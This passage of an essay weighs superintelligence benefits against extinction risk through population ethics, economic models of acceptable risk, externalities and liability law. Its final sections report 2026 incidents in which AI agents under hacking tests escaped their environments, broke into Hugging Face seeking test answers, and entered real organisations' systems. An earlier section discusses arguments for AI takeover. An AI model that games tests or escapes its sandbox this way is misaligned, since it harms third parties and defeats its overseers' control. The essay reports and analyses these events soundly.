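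Thorstad's objection weakens some conclusions more than others, and a modest delay can be worthwhile even if humanity's future is short. If the risk stayed at 20% a century for ever, humanity could expect to last about 450 more years. A year's delay would then have to lower extinction risk by roughly 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. This is about two million times the original figure of one billionth, but still less than the 0.76 points needed for the delay to benefit people alive today.

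It changes the treatment of path harms much more. With a population of 10 billion, 450 years contain about 45 billion lives of 100 years each. A path harm that killed 10 million people would then matter as much as a 0.02-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. That is over 200,000 times as much as before, so analysts who accept his figures can't leave such harms out.

### People who may never exist

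This arithmetic depends on the assumption that creating happy people is good. Many philosophers deny this because someone who never exists can't miss out on anything. If they are right, creating the 10³⁸ possible lives would add no value, and neither would creating more. Thorstad notes that this kind of neutrality about creating people may defeat the argument even when the numbers are astronomical, whereas other objections only reduce the numbers.

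Bostrom explains why such a view excludes nearly everyone in the distant future, not just people who would exist only if we colonised space. Any major decision changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so different policies lead to entirely different people being born. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each existing life. In 2003, he put that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. The loss is much larger if people now alive might live to enjoy the end state, a case he examines in his later calculation for existing people.

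Neutrality seems to imply that we have no reason to avoid conceiving a child who would certainly live in agony, since it holds that possible people give us no reasons. Defenders usually answer that the suffering child would exist and have a complaint, while a happy child we don't conceive never could. That explains why misery counts against creating someone. But it is hard to believe that happiness counts for nothing in favour of creating them, because if only misery counted, we should avoid having any children who might suffer at all.

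People who are unsure whether possible lives count fully can't easily compromise by giving that view a small weight. If we give it a 1% chance and multiply by 10³⁸ lives, those lives still dominate the decision, and the problem of fanaticism returns.

### Utilitarians at AI companies

The researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks concern for the size of the future could make people reckless instead of careful. He argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians care about total wellbeing and not about who has it. If AIs can be happy, and the universe could hold far more happy AIs than happy humans, he thinks utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create those AIs.

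He is right that the theory can have this result. Suppose that keeping humans in charge for ever would guarantee our survival but limit total wellbeing to a thousandth of what flourishing AIs could achieve. Someone who cared only about the total would hand over control even if there was a 99% chance that doing so would kill everyone and leave nothing good behind. So the size of the future favours caution only when caution doesn't reduce that size. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, so under his definitions a future without *Homo sapiens* isn't necessarily a catastrophe, though he warns that successors might lack the qualities we value.

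Hendrycks has less evidence that anyone at an AI company would act this way. He cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and believing that AI will be morally superior doesn't make someone a utilitarian. The estimates also cover AI professionals in general, so they can't show that, as Hendrycks suggests, such views are common among the industry's leaders.

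He also describes personal ties between Anthropic's staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Amodei once shared a house with one of its leading figures, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties show that the movement has influence at the company, but not what a person would do if human survival conflicted with the happiness of machines.

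Hendrycks's best evidence concerns people who have said openly that AIs should take over. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which he thinks are more likely than humans to get moral questions right. But Hendrycks links Adelstein to a think tank, Forethought, not to an AI company. Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one, but Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator.

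Others in the industry have seemed unconcerned about human extinction. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page called efforts to prevent it "speciesist", and that the computer scientist Richard Sutton said we should not resist being succeeded. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian MPs that some people building AI want it to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. These views are alarming, but they concern evolution and intelligence, and Hendrycks himself distinguishes them from utilitarianism.

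He concedes that perhaps none of the people with ties to effective altruism would endorse extinction. Simpler motives could also explain why companies press on. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes Anthropic's reason, that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The article also mentions a planned share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. The Canadian witness likewise listed money and the fear of being overtaken among the motives.

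The member who started the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* called the essay excellent and thought effective altruists should be ready to answer it. One commenter replied that the movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. Another argued that a misaligned ASI would pursue arbitrary goals and not anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted AIs to inherit the universe would first have to learn how to control what they value. A third answered that a misaligned system might still be very good at maximising its own wellbeing, and kill humans in the process.

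Commenters also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartial concern for everyone's welfare because he dislikes its conclusions, and said slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. He prefers "Eigenism", in which each person gives more weight to others who are more closely connected to them. This would protect humans from replacement, but one commenter thought it might also excuse favouring one's own race or sex. Hendrycks denies that it would.

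Bostrom's ratio suggests a further reply. If the future could last a billion years, a century spent finding out whether AIs have feelings and whether we can trust them would take up a ten-millionth of it. A utilitarian who hopes for a universe of happy machines should therefore be in no hurry to hand it over to them. This reply fails if waiting would permanently rule out the handover. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep humans in control of everything, and employees releasing an AI to prevent what they see as a permanent loss. Utilitarian reasoning would be most dangerous in this case, though he gives no example of anyone at an AI company who has proposed releasing an AI for this reason.

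## How economic models weigh growth against extinction

Bostrom counts the benefits of ASI in years and lives, but economists more often start from consumption, the goods and services people use, and ask how much danger a richer life is worth. Charles Jones of Stanford set out a simple model of this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), first released as a working paper in 2023.

### Forty years of 10% growth

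Jones imagines an AI that people can switch on for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. When they switch it off, growth stops and consumption stays at its new level for ever. A planner, meaning an imaginary official who wants the highest expected welfare, chooses the number of years. (To keep the algebra simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at the start.)

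The planner needs to know what a year of life is worth. Jones puts it at about $250,000 in the United States, where average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. If one more year of AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is about 6% of a year's consumption. The planner switches the AI on because the gain, at 10%, is larger.

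As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption. Suppose utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When consumption is *c* times today's, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln *c* years' consumption. The planner keeps the AI running until the cost of the risk has caught up with the gain from growth:

1% × (6 + ln *c*) = 10%.

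So ln *c* is 4 and *c* is about 55. Reaching that level takes 40 years at 10% growth a year, and the chance of surviving those 40 years at a 1% annual risk is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. The planner therefore accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer if humanity survives. For comparison, American income per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the first year of AI brings a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%, so the planner never switches it on. The planner would use AI only if the annual risk were below about 1.67%. At 1.5%, the planner would run the AI for nearly seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

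A lower yearly risk can lead the planner to accept a higher total risk of extinction. If the risk is only 0.1% a year, then by the same formula the planner should run the AI for 940 years, with a 61% chance of extinction along the way. This happens because, under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds as much utility as the last.

### Why unlimited wealth may justify only a small risk

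The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. Under logarithmic utility, γ is 1, and doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. The same doubling cuts that value to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3.

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With γ at 2 and a year of life worth six years' consumption, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/*c*. Utility today is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5 and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but no level of consumption raises it to 7. A two-in-three chance of being 55 times richer is now worth about 4.7, much less than today's utility of 6. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years instead of 40 and accepts a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, these figures fall to 2.4 years and 2%.

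In a second model by Jones, the planner either launches the AI right away, with a one-time risk of extinction, or never launches it. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and with AI it either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately.

The result for infinite consumption is easy to work out when γ is 2. The gain is from 6 to 7, so if people would otherwise stay at today's standard of living for ever, the planner would accept a risk of 1/7, or 14%. But people are already getting richer without AI. Allowing for discounting, ordinary growth will bring half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is 7.1%. More generally, it is

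1/[1 + (γ − 1)*v*] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)*g*₀/*d*],

where *v* is the value of a year of life (6), *g*₀ is growth without AI (2%), and *d* is the discount rate, net of births, plus the mortality hazard (1% + 1%). With γ at 3, this is 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%.

These are the largest risks that Jones's planner would accept:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited wealth, half the death rate |
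|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

People with the same utility function should make different choices about AI if their incomes differ. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption to someone who consumes twice the American average, and 2.5 years to someone who consumes half of it. In the first model, the richer person would never switch the AI on at a 1% risk, while the poorer one would. The poorer person has a reason to gamble only if the growth reaches them, which Jones assumes.

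### When AI also lengthens life

The acceptable risk of extinction is much higher in the last two columns of the table. These columns assume that AI also halves the mortality hazard, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, and they offset the risk of extinction directly because both affect people's chances of being alive.

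Longer life alone accounts for most of the effect. Without AI, discounting and death together reduce the value of future years by 2% a year, so the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of present life. With AI the rate is 1.5%, so the future is worth about 67 years. Since 50 is 75% of 67, the planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction even if AI made nobody richer.

Jones assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever, which gives AI credit for every improvement in medicine. If ordinary research would halve the death rate in 50 years, the 25% falls to about 16%. Jones also assumes that if humanity survives, people are certain to live longer. If they had only an even chance of this, the 29% in the table would fall to about 19%.

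This assumption matters even more when we care more about the future. When Jones lowers the discount rate with γ at 2, the risk worth taking for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, as Bostrom's argument about the size of the future would suggest. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. At the lower discount rate, the future is worth 182 years without AI and 2,000 with it, because a small permanent difference in death rates adds up over a very long time.

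I would not read this as a longtermist case for gambling. It depends on nobody ever finding another way to lengthen life, and on the launch being now or never. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. He also notes that he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, while many of us think extinction is worse.

### A much stricter planner

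Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study transformative AI (TAI), which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect an explosion of growth only if TAI takes over the important decisions, since slow human managers and politicians would otherwise hold the economy back. Extinction could then come about because TAI has the wrong goals from the start, or because it has good goals at first but nobody can correct them when circumstances change. If *p*₁ is the chance that TAI arrives, *p*₂ that it takes over, *p*₃ that its goals are wrong, and *p*₄ that nobody can correct goals that started out right, the chance of doom is

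*p*₁*p*₂[*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃)*p*₄].

If all four are 50%, this comes to 19%.

In the main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and TAI raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. The planner would build TAI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. But the planner would also build a TAI that was certain to kill everyone, provided this happened at least 196 years later. The two thresholds are equivalent, because at a 3% discount rate a loss in 196 years has about 0.28% of the weight of a loss today. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never build TAI.

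The 0.28% figure is much lower than Jones's mostly because Growiec and Prettner value life far more highly. They set utility to zero at a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six for Jones. If we put Jones's six into their calculation (a correction they do not make), the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%, or from about 0.001% to about 8% with γ at 2. So I don't think their paper shows that TAI has to be almost perfectly safe, though 8% or 16% is still below many experts' estimates of the danger.

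They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make TAI safe. Even under logarithmic utility, which makes the planner fairly tolerant of extinction risk, removing a 10% risk is worth 87.5% of consumption every year forever. When consumption grows at 30% a year, a cut that large leaves people only about seven years behind where they would have been.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses more familiar numbers to estimate how much spending could be justified. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones finds that if the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. He compares this with COVID, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality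 risk of about 0.3%.

How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. A programme that removes only a tenth of the 1% risk is worth $10,000 per person. The argument for spending doesn't require anyone to give up ASI, so people who disagree about delaying it could still agree to fund work on reducing the risk.

### What a pause could add

In Jones's first model the economy stops growing when the AI is off, which makes switching it off look worse than it is. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) instead assumes consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, and spreads the risk over the years of use. With these changes, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37 in one case, and no longer runs it at all in another.

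Houlden also lets the planner pause while researchers make the AI safer. He considers an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and assumes that a six-month pause would cut the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises welfare by 3.27%. It helps only when extra consumption loses value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. Otherwise, people lose more from delayed growth than they gain in safety.

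He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, and originally reported that the best length was often zero. In August 2025 he added a correction, because his code had found plans that were better than similar plans but had missed better ones that differed more. The best plans found by the new code include pauses that the old code's plans did not.

The option to pause can make a large difference. Suppose γ is 2, the discount rate is 2%, and each year of pause removes about 10% of the remaining yearly risk. If the planner can't pause, the best plan is to run the AI for about 2.4 years. If it can pause, it does better by waiting about 14 years, until the yearly risk has dropped to 0.25%, and then running the AI for six. The total risk of extinction falls from 2.4% to 1.5%, and 20 years from now people are nearly three times as rich as under the plan without a pause. This example uses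 Houlden's assumptions but is not his.

A planner who expects consumption to lose value quickly may still accept a pause, because waiting makes it possible to run the AI for longer at less risk. But this benefit depends on safety work being done during the pause, and Houlden warns that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer.

### Waiting is dangerous too

Damon Binder's timing model, which Houlden mentions as an alternative, leaves out consumption and asks only when to launch a superintelligence to give humanity the best chance of survival. Until the launch, nuclear war, engineered plagues and other dangers could kill everyone at a yearly rate μ. After a successful launch, these dangers are gone. If safety work lowers the launch risk *p* at a rate *r*, we can put μ into Bostrom's timing formula in place of each person's own death rate. It is then best to launch when

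*p* = μ/(μ + *r*).

If μ is 0.1% and *r* is 10%, people should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1%. If safety work can't lower the risk any further, they should eventually launch, however high the risk, because a constant danger will otherwise kill them in the end.

A government that fears its own destruction may prefer to launch a superintelligence much sooner. If it thinks it has a 1% chance a year of falling in a nuclear war, it should be willing to launch at a 9% risk. This means safety research can lead to a premature launch. Suppose a new technique, shared with everyone, lowers the launch risk from 12% to 8%. The government would have waited at 12% but will launch at 8%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk is 1%.

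Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress in technology as a whole usually makes our long-run survival more likely. If nuclear weapons and engineered viruses have put us in a time of perils, getting through it quickly helps. If people face a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction for 100 years before reaching safety, they have nearly a 10% chance of dying out on the way. If they develop twice as fast and reach safety in 50 years, the chance is about 5%. If they never reach safety, extinction is eventually certain at either speed.

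Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to lead eventually to safety, because richer people are willing to pay more for it. Poor people accept dangerous technologies. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they spend more on protection. The danger therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines, is above 1. This decline makes Jones's planner reluctant to gamble, but it makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner hopeful about the future. In their main example, the yearly risk is now 0.1% and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

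This works only if protective technologies and policies speed up as well. In another of their examples, dangerous technology develops faster while safety measures improve at the old pace, and the chance of survival falls to zero. A race to build ASI could easily create this imbalance, since money and talent are going into AI rather than technology in general.

The hope that richer societies will choose safety is also open to doubt. A forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, cites Carl Shulman's objection that the paper treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity. Competing companies or governments might spend much less on safety than citizens would want. According to a summary of his paper, Thorstad also objected that the earlier version attributes the danger to consumption, when technology is the more likely cause. The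 2024 model addresses this objection by making the danger rise with technology.

Launching ASI is also different from living with nuclear weapons, because most of the danger may come from the launch itself. Developing technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk if each carries a fixed risk, but it does raise the total if developing many at once makes each more dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Their *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) still concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. But slowing one dangerous project is different from stopping growth. At their figure of 0.1% yearly risk from everything else, delaying ASI by a year makes survival more likely even if it lowers the launch risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

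### Path harms in the models

None of these models includes path harms, such as sudden unemployment or a cyberattack that kills thousands. This omission matters more when utility has a ceiling. With γ at 2, Jones's 10% growth makes the surviving future only about 5% better than a future without AI. If path harms took away 2% of the survivors' welfare, about as much as each losing one year of life, the acceptable risk would fall from 4.9% to 3%. If they took away 5%, the planner would refuse even an AI with no risk of extinction. If AI also halved the death rate, the same 2% loss would lower the acceptable risk only from 29% to about 28%.

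| Model | What survivors get | Path harms left out | What the omission favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Fast growth or unlimited wealth, in some cases with half the death rate | Layoffs, accidents short of extinction, unequal gains | Speed |
| Growiec and Prettner | Growth of about 30% a year under a TAI with good goals | Accidents, misuse, poverty among people whose labour nobody needs | Speed |
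| Houlden | Fast growth while AI is on, 2% afterwards | Harms from using AI, harms from other systems during a pause | Speed for harms from using AI, caution for harms during a pause |
| Binder | Permanent safety | All harms short of extinction | Speed if racing causes them, caution if waiting does |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Growing wealth and falling danger | Disasters that new technology causes without ending civilisation | Speed |

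Some models omit benefits that would strengthen the case for ASI. Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their main results, which makes their planner more cautious. An ASI that prevented nuclear war would be worth more than Jones assumes, but one that helped people make new weapons would be worth less.

### More of the same, or something better

Making the benefit larger often changes these results surprisingly little. With γ at 2, raising the benefit from 10% growth to unlimited wealth adds only about two percentage points to the risk that Jones's planner will accept. Treating part of the benefit as longer life adds 24 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner's result rises from 0.28% to 16% when the value of a year of life changes but the growth from TAI stays the same.

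How rich ASI would make us doesn't determine γ. Economists estimate it from people's ordinary choices, and nobody has had to decide whether to risk their life for 55 times today's income. Many of those estimates are above 1, which is a good reason to doubt the planner's choice to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction, but they are weaker evidence on whether utility has an upper limit at very high wealth.

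The ceiling might also rise. Houlden relays Trammell's point that someone with unlimited money today can live better than someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago, because people have since invented new things to buy, such as medicines. If ASI's inventions doubled the ceiling in Jones's model, 10% growth would justify a 53% risk of extinction instead of 4.9%, even with γ at 2 and no change in the death rate. Anyone who justifies a large risk by the wealth ASI would bring therefore has to argue that ASI would make possible kinds of life that money can't buy now and that would be far better than the lives people already have.

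## Costs that fall on people outside the decision

The planners in these models count everybody's gains and losses. A company deciding whether to launch a powerful AI has more reason to count its own, along with whatever other people can make it pay. Suppose a firm expects to gain 10 from a launch that has a 1% chance of causing losses of 5,000 to others. If the firm owns only 100, nobody can collect more than that after an accident. The firm therefore expects to pay 1% of 100, which is 1, and it launches because it expects to come out 9 ahead. But the expected loss to others is 1% of 5,000, or 50, so society as a whole loses 40. (The payment of 1 doesn't change society's total, because it only moves money from the firm to the victims.)

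Now suppose the launch would also bring benefits worth 60 to people who never pay the firm, such as patients who recover because of research that builds on the firm's work. Society then gains 20 overall, so the launch is a good idea. The firm still expects 9, because it leaves out the 60 and nearly all of the 50. If a court could somehow make the firm pay for all the damage while others kept the benefits, it would expect to lose 40 and cancel a launch worth 20 to society.

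The firm also has to decide how careful to be. Say that safeguards costing 4 would cut the chance of the accident to 0.1%:

| | Launch without safeguards | Launch with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain before any damages | 10 | 6 |
| Damages the firm expects to pay | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss to others | 50 | 5 |
| Benefit to others | 60 | 60 |
| Firm's expected result | 9 | 5.9 |
| Society's expected result | 20 | 61 |

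The safeguards are worth 41 to society, but they would leave the firm 3.1 worse off, so the firm omits them. The benefit of 60 is a reason to launch, but it doesn't justify omitting the safeguards, because people get it with or without them. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would add the safeguards and still launch, with an expected profit of 1.

### How much of the value innovators keep

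The figure of 60 for the benefit to others may be far too low. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) concluded that most of the benefit from technological advances between 1948 and 2001 went to consumers. His central estimate is that American producers captured only about 2.2% of the social returns. Innovators initially capture roughly 7% of the value, and imitation and competition then reduce their share by about 20% a year.

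If the firm in the example kept 2.2% of the value it created, its gain of 10 would imply benefits of about 445 to everyone else. Society would have a net gain of about 405 even without safeguards. Markets would also supply too little innovation, because a firm would not start a project that cost 15 to develop and earned it 10, however much other people benefited. ITIF, an American think tank on technology policy, describes research in which each dollar spent on innovation returns between $4 and $20 to society (ITIF 2020).

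These are averages over past innovations, few of which had any chance of killing everyone. They also don't measure what one company adds by going ahead. If a competitor would launch the same system six months later, the company only gives the world the system six months sooner. Spread evenly over 20 years, benefits of 445 come to about 11 in six months, which is less than an expected loss of 50. If the competitor's launch would be just as dangerous, though, stopping one company would prevent little of that loss. ASI might also let its owner keep a larger share of the benefits than past innovators did, because competitors may be unable to imitate a system that keeps improving itself.

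AI investment already benefits some people who have no part in decisions about AI. Investors put $366 billion of venture capital into California's AI industry in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, which benefits people who rely on the state's schools and hospitals. But an industry that can raise this much doesn't look short of funds. Underinvestment seems more plausible in safety research, because competitors share the benefits.

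### When to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a promising technology should spread when nobody knows whether it will prove harmful. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation, cyberattacks or mass unemployment, which they call a "disaster". If this happens, every sector that has switched suffers damage each year, and some can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after everyone could see that they harmed learning.

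People learn about the danger by waiting. In the main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

If *N* and *O* are what a sector can produce with the new and old technologies, it should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

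The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (5%), and *η* is the chance that the sector then can't switch back (50%). The square brackets contain the cost of being stuck, which is the old output the sector gives up plus the damage in excess of the new output. *δ* is the damage as a multiple of that output, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

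Sectors where the damage would be small should switch first, and the rest should follow as the fear of disaster fades. The example sets the discount rate at 4% and the old technology's growth at 2%, and lets *δ* range from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the most dangerous. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years since the technology appeared | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
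|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the technology that grows faster should spread more slowly, even though faster growth makes it more useful, because the model assumes that damage grows along with the technology's power. A better system is also a better tool for misuse. At a 4% discount rate, damage that grows by 2.6% a year forever adds up to about 71 times the first year's damage, and damage that grows by 3.8% a year adds up to 500 times. Getting stuck with the faster technology is therefore about seven times as bad, while waiting another year means losing only a year's extra output.

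The result holds only if damage is large as well as proportional to productivity, as the abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), states. In that version's appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also consider damage that stays the same however good the technology gets, and in that case faster growth calls for faster adoption. They think many of the dangers people expect from AI grow with its abilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks, though better AI may also improve the defences.

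The discount rate matters just as much. If we raise it from 4% to 6% and change nothing else, all sectors should have the faster technology after about 24 years and the slower one after about 31. So the surprising result depends on a growth rate that almost equals the discount rate. The model also can't represent permanent growth of 10% or 30% a year, which people often expect from ASI, because the future would then have infinite value at any ordinary discount rate.

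Acemoglu and Lensman's model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they could learn only by using it, they would learn nothing under a total ban, and it might be best to try the technology in a few of the safest sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case for future work. Their argument for gradual adoption doesn't require people to dislike risk, unlike much of the caution in Jones's model.

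Firms switch too soon in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, a firm bears the square root of the social damage, so in a sector where *δ* is 4 it acts as if *δ* were 2. If the technology grows by 2.6% a year, the best time for society to have that sector switch is after about 40 years, but the firm switches after about 29. Sectors can also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so platforms might be among the first to adopt the technology when they should be the last.

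### The harms of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a harm of this kind. By California's account, about 700 OpenAI agents took part. They were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills, and Hugging Face's investigators think they went looking for the answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found two flaws in Hugging Face's own software that had helped the agents get in. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests.

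The measured damage is therefore small, though Hugging Face still had to investigate and contain the attack. Commercial AI tools refused to help because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from a crime, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai that it could run on its own machines. Z.ai's model was a positive externality that helped the company deal with a negative one from another AI developer.

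People disagree about who was at fault. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that it missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some security researchers blame human error in setting up the test. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 of those incidents public. Losing control of an agent doesn't always lead to an attack, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

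OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. That other companies cause similar harm is a reason to hold all of them responsible, including OpenAI.

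At least eight American states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. British Columbia is suing over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Someone who follows ChatGPT's bad medical advice at least chose to use it, even if they didn't know the danger, but the children at the school made no such choice.

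Job losses are harder to classify. In August 2026, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers by AI, but they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The 19% is a gap between the two groups, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If both groups had started at the same level and employment of the peers had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 11%.

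Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done at home, and firms may avoid hiring beginners whom they can't train in person. One way to separate the two explanations is to look at jobs where only one of them applies. Young people should also be losing ground in on-site jobs that AI can help with if AI is the cause, and in remote jobs that AI can't do if remote work is the cause.

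Even if AI caused the whole gap, part of each worker's loss is somebody else's gain. Suppose an employer replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year with an AI that does the same work for $20,000. The worker is idle for a year, then finds a job paying $40,000 a year and produces that much value in it. The employer immediately starts saving $30,000 a year. Society loses $20,000 in the first year, because it pays for the AI while the worker produces nothing, and gains $20,000 in every later year. The employer has no reason to care how long the worker is idle, so it may replace people faster than the economy can find new work for them. The worker also remains $10,000 a year poorer, and whether those who gain owe the worker anything for this loss is a separate moral question.

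### Making developers bear the costs

Under a negligence rule, a developer is liable for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court therefore has to judge its safeguards, and missed warning signs count against it. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, so it has to decide for itself which safeguards are worth paying for. This rule is attractive for AI because the developer usually knows far more about its tests than any judge could.

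Such claims have already reached American courts. In September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

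According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. With two named defendants and 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If the court treated each of the 17,600 recorded actions as a violation, the total would be $88 million. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue, but wants OpenAI to provide more than that, $100 million of computing power, for research on defences. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests its models, which could cost it much more than the fines.

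Liability works badly when the possible damage is larger than the developer's wealth. The firm in the example can lose only 100, so cutting the risk of an accident from 1% to 0.1% saves it 0.9 in expected damages. It won't spend 4 on that cut. Courts could charge more for near misses. If half of all launches like this one led to a minor break-in, a charge of 100 for each break-in would make the firm expect to pay about 50. But firms would then have a strong reason to hide break-ins, and Bonta already accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office full details of its incidents.

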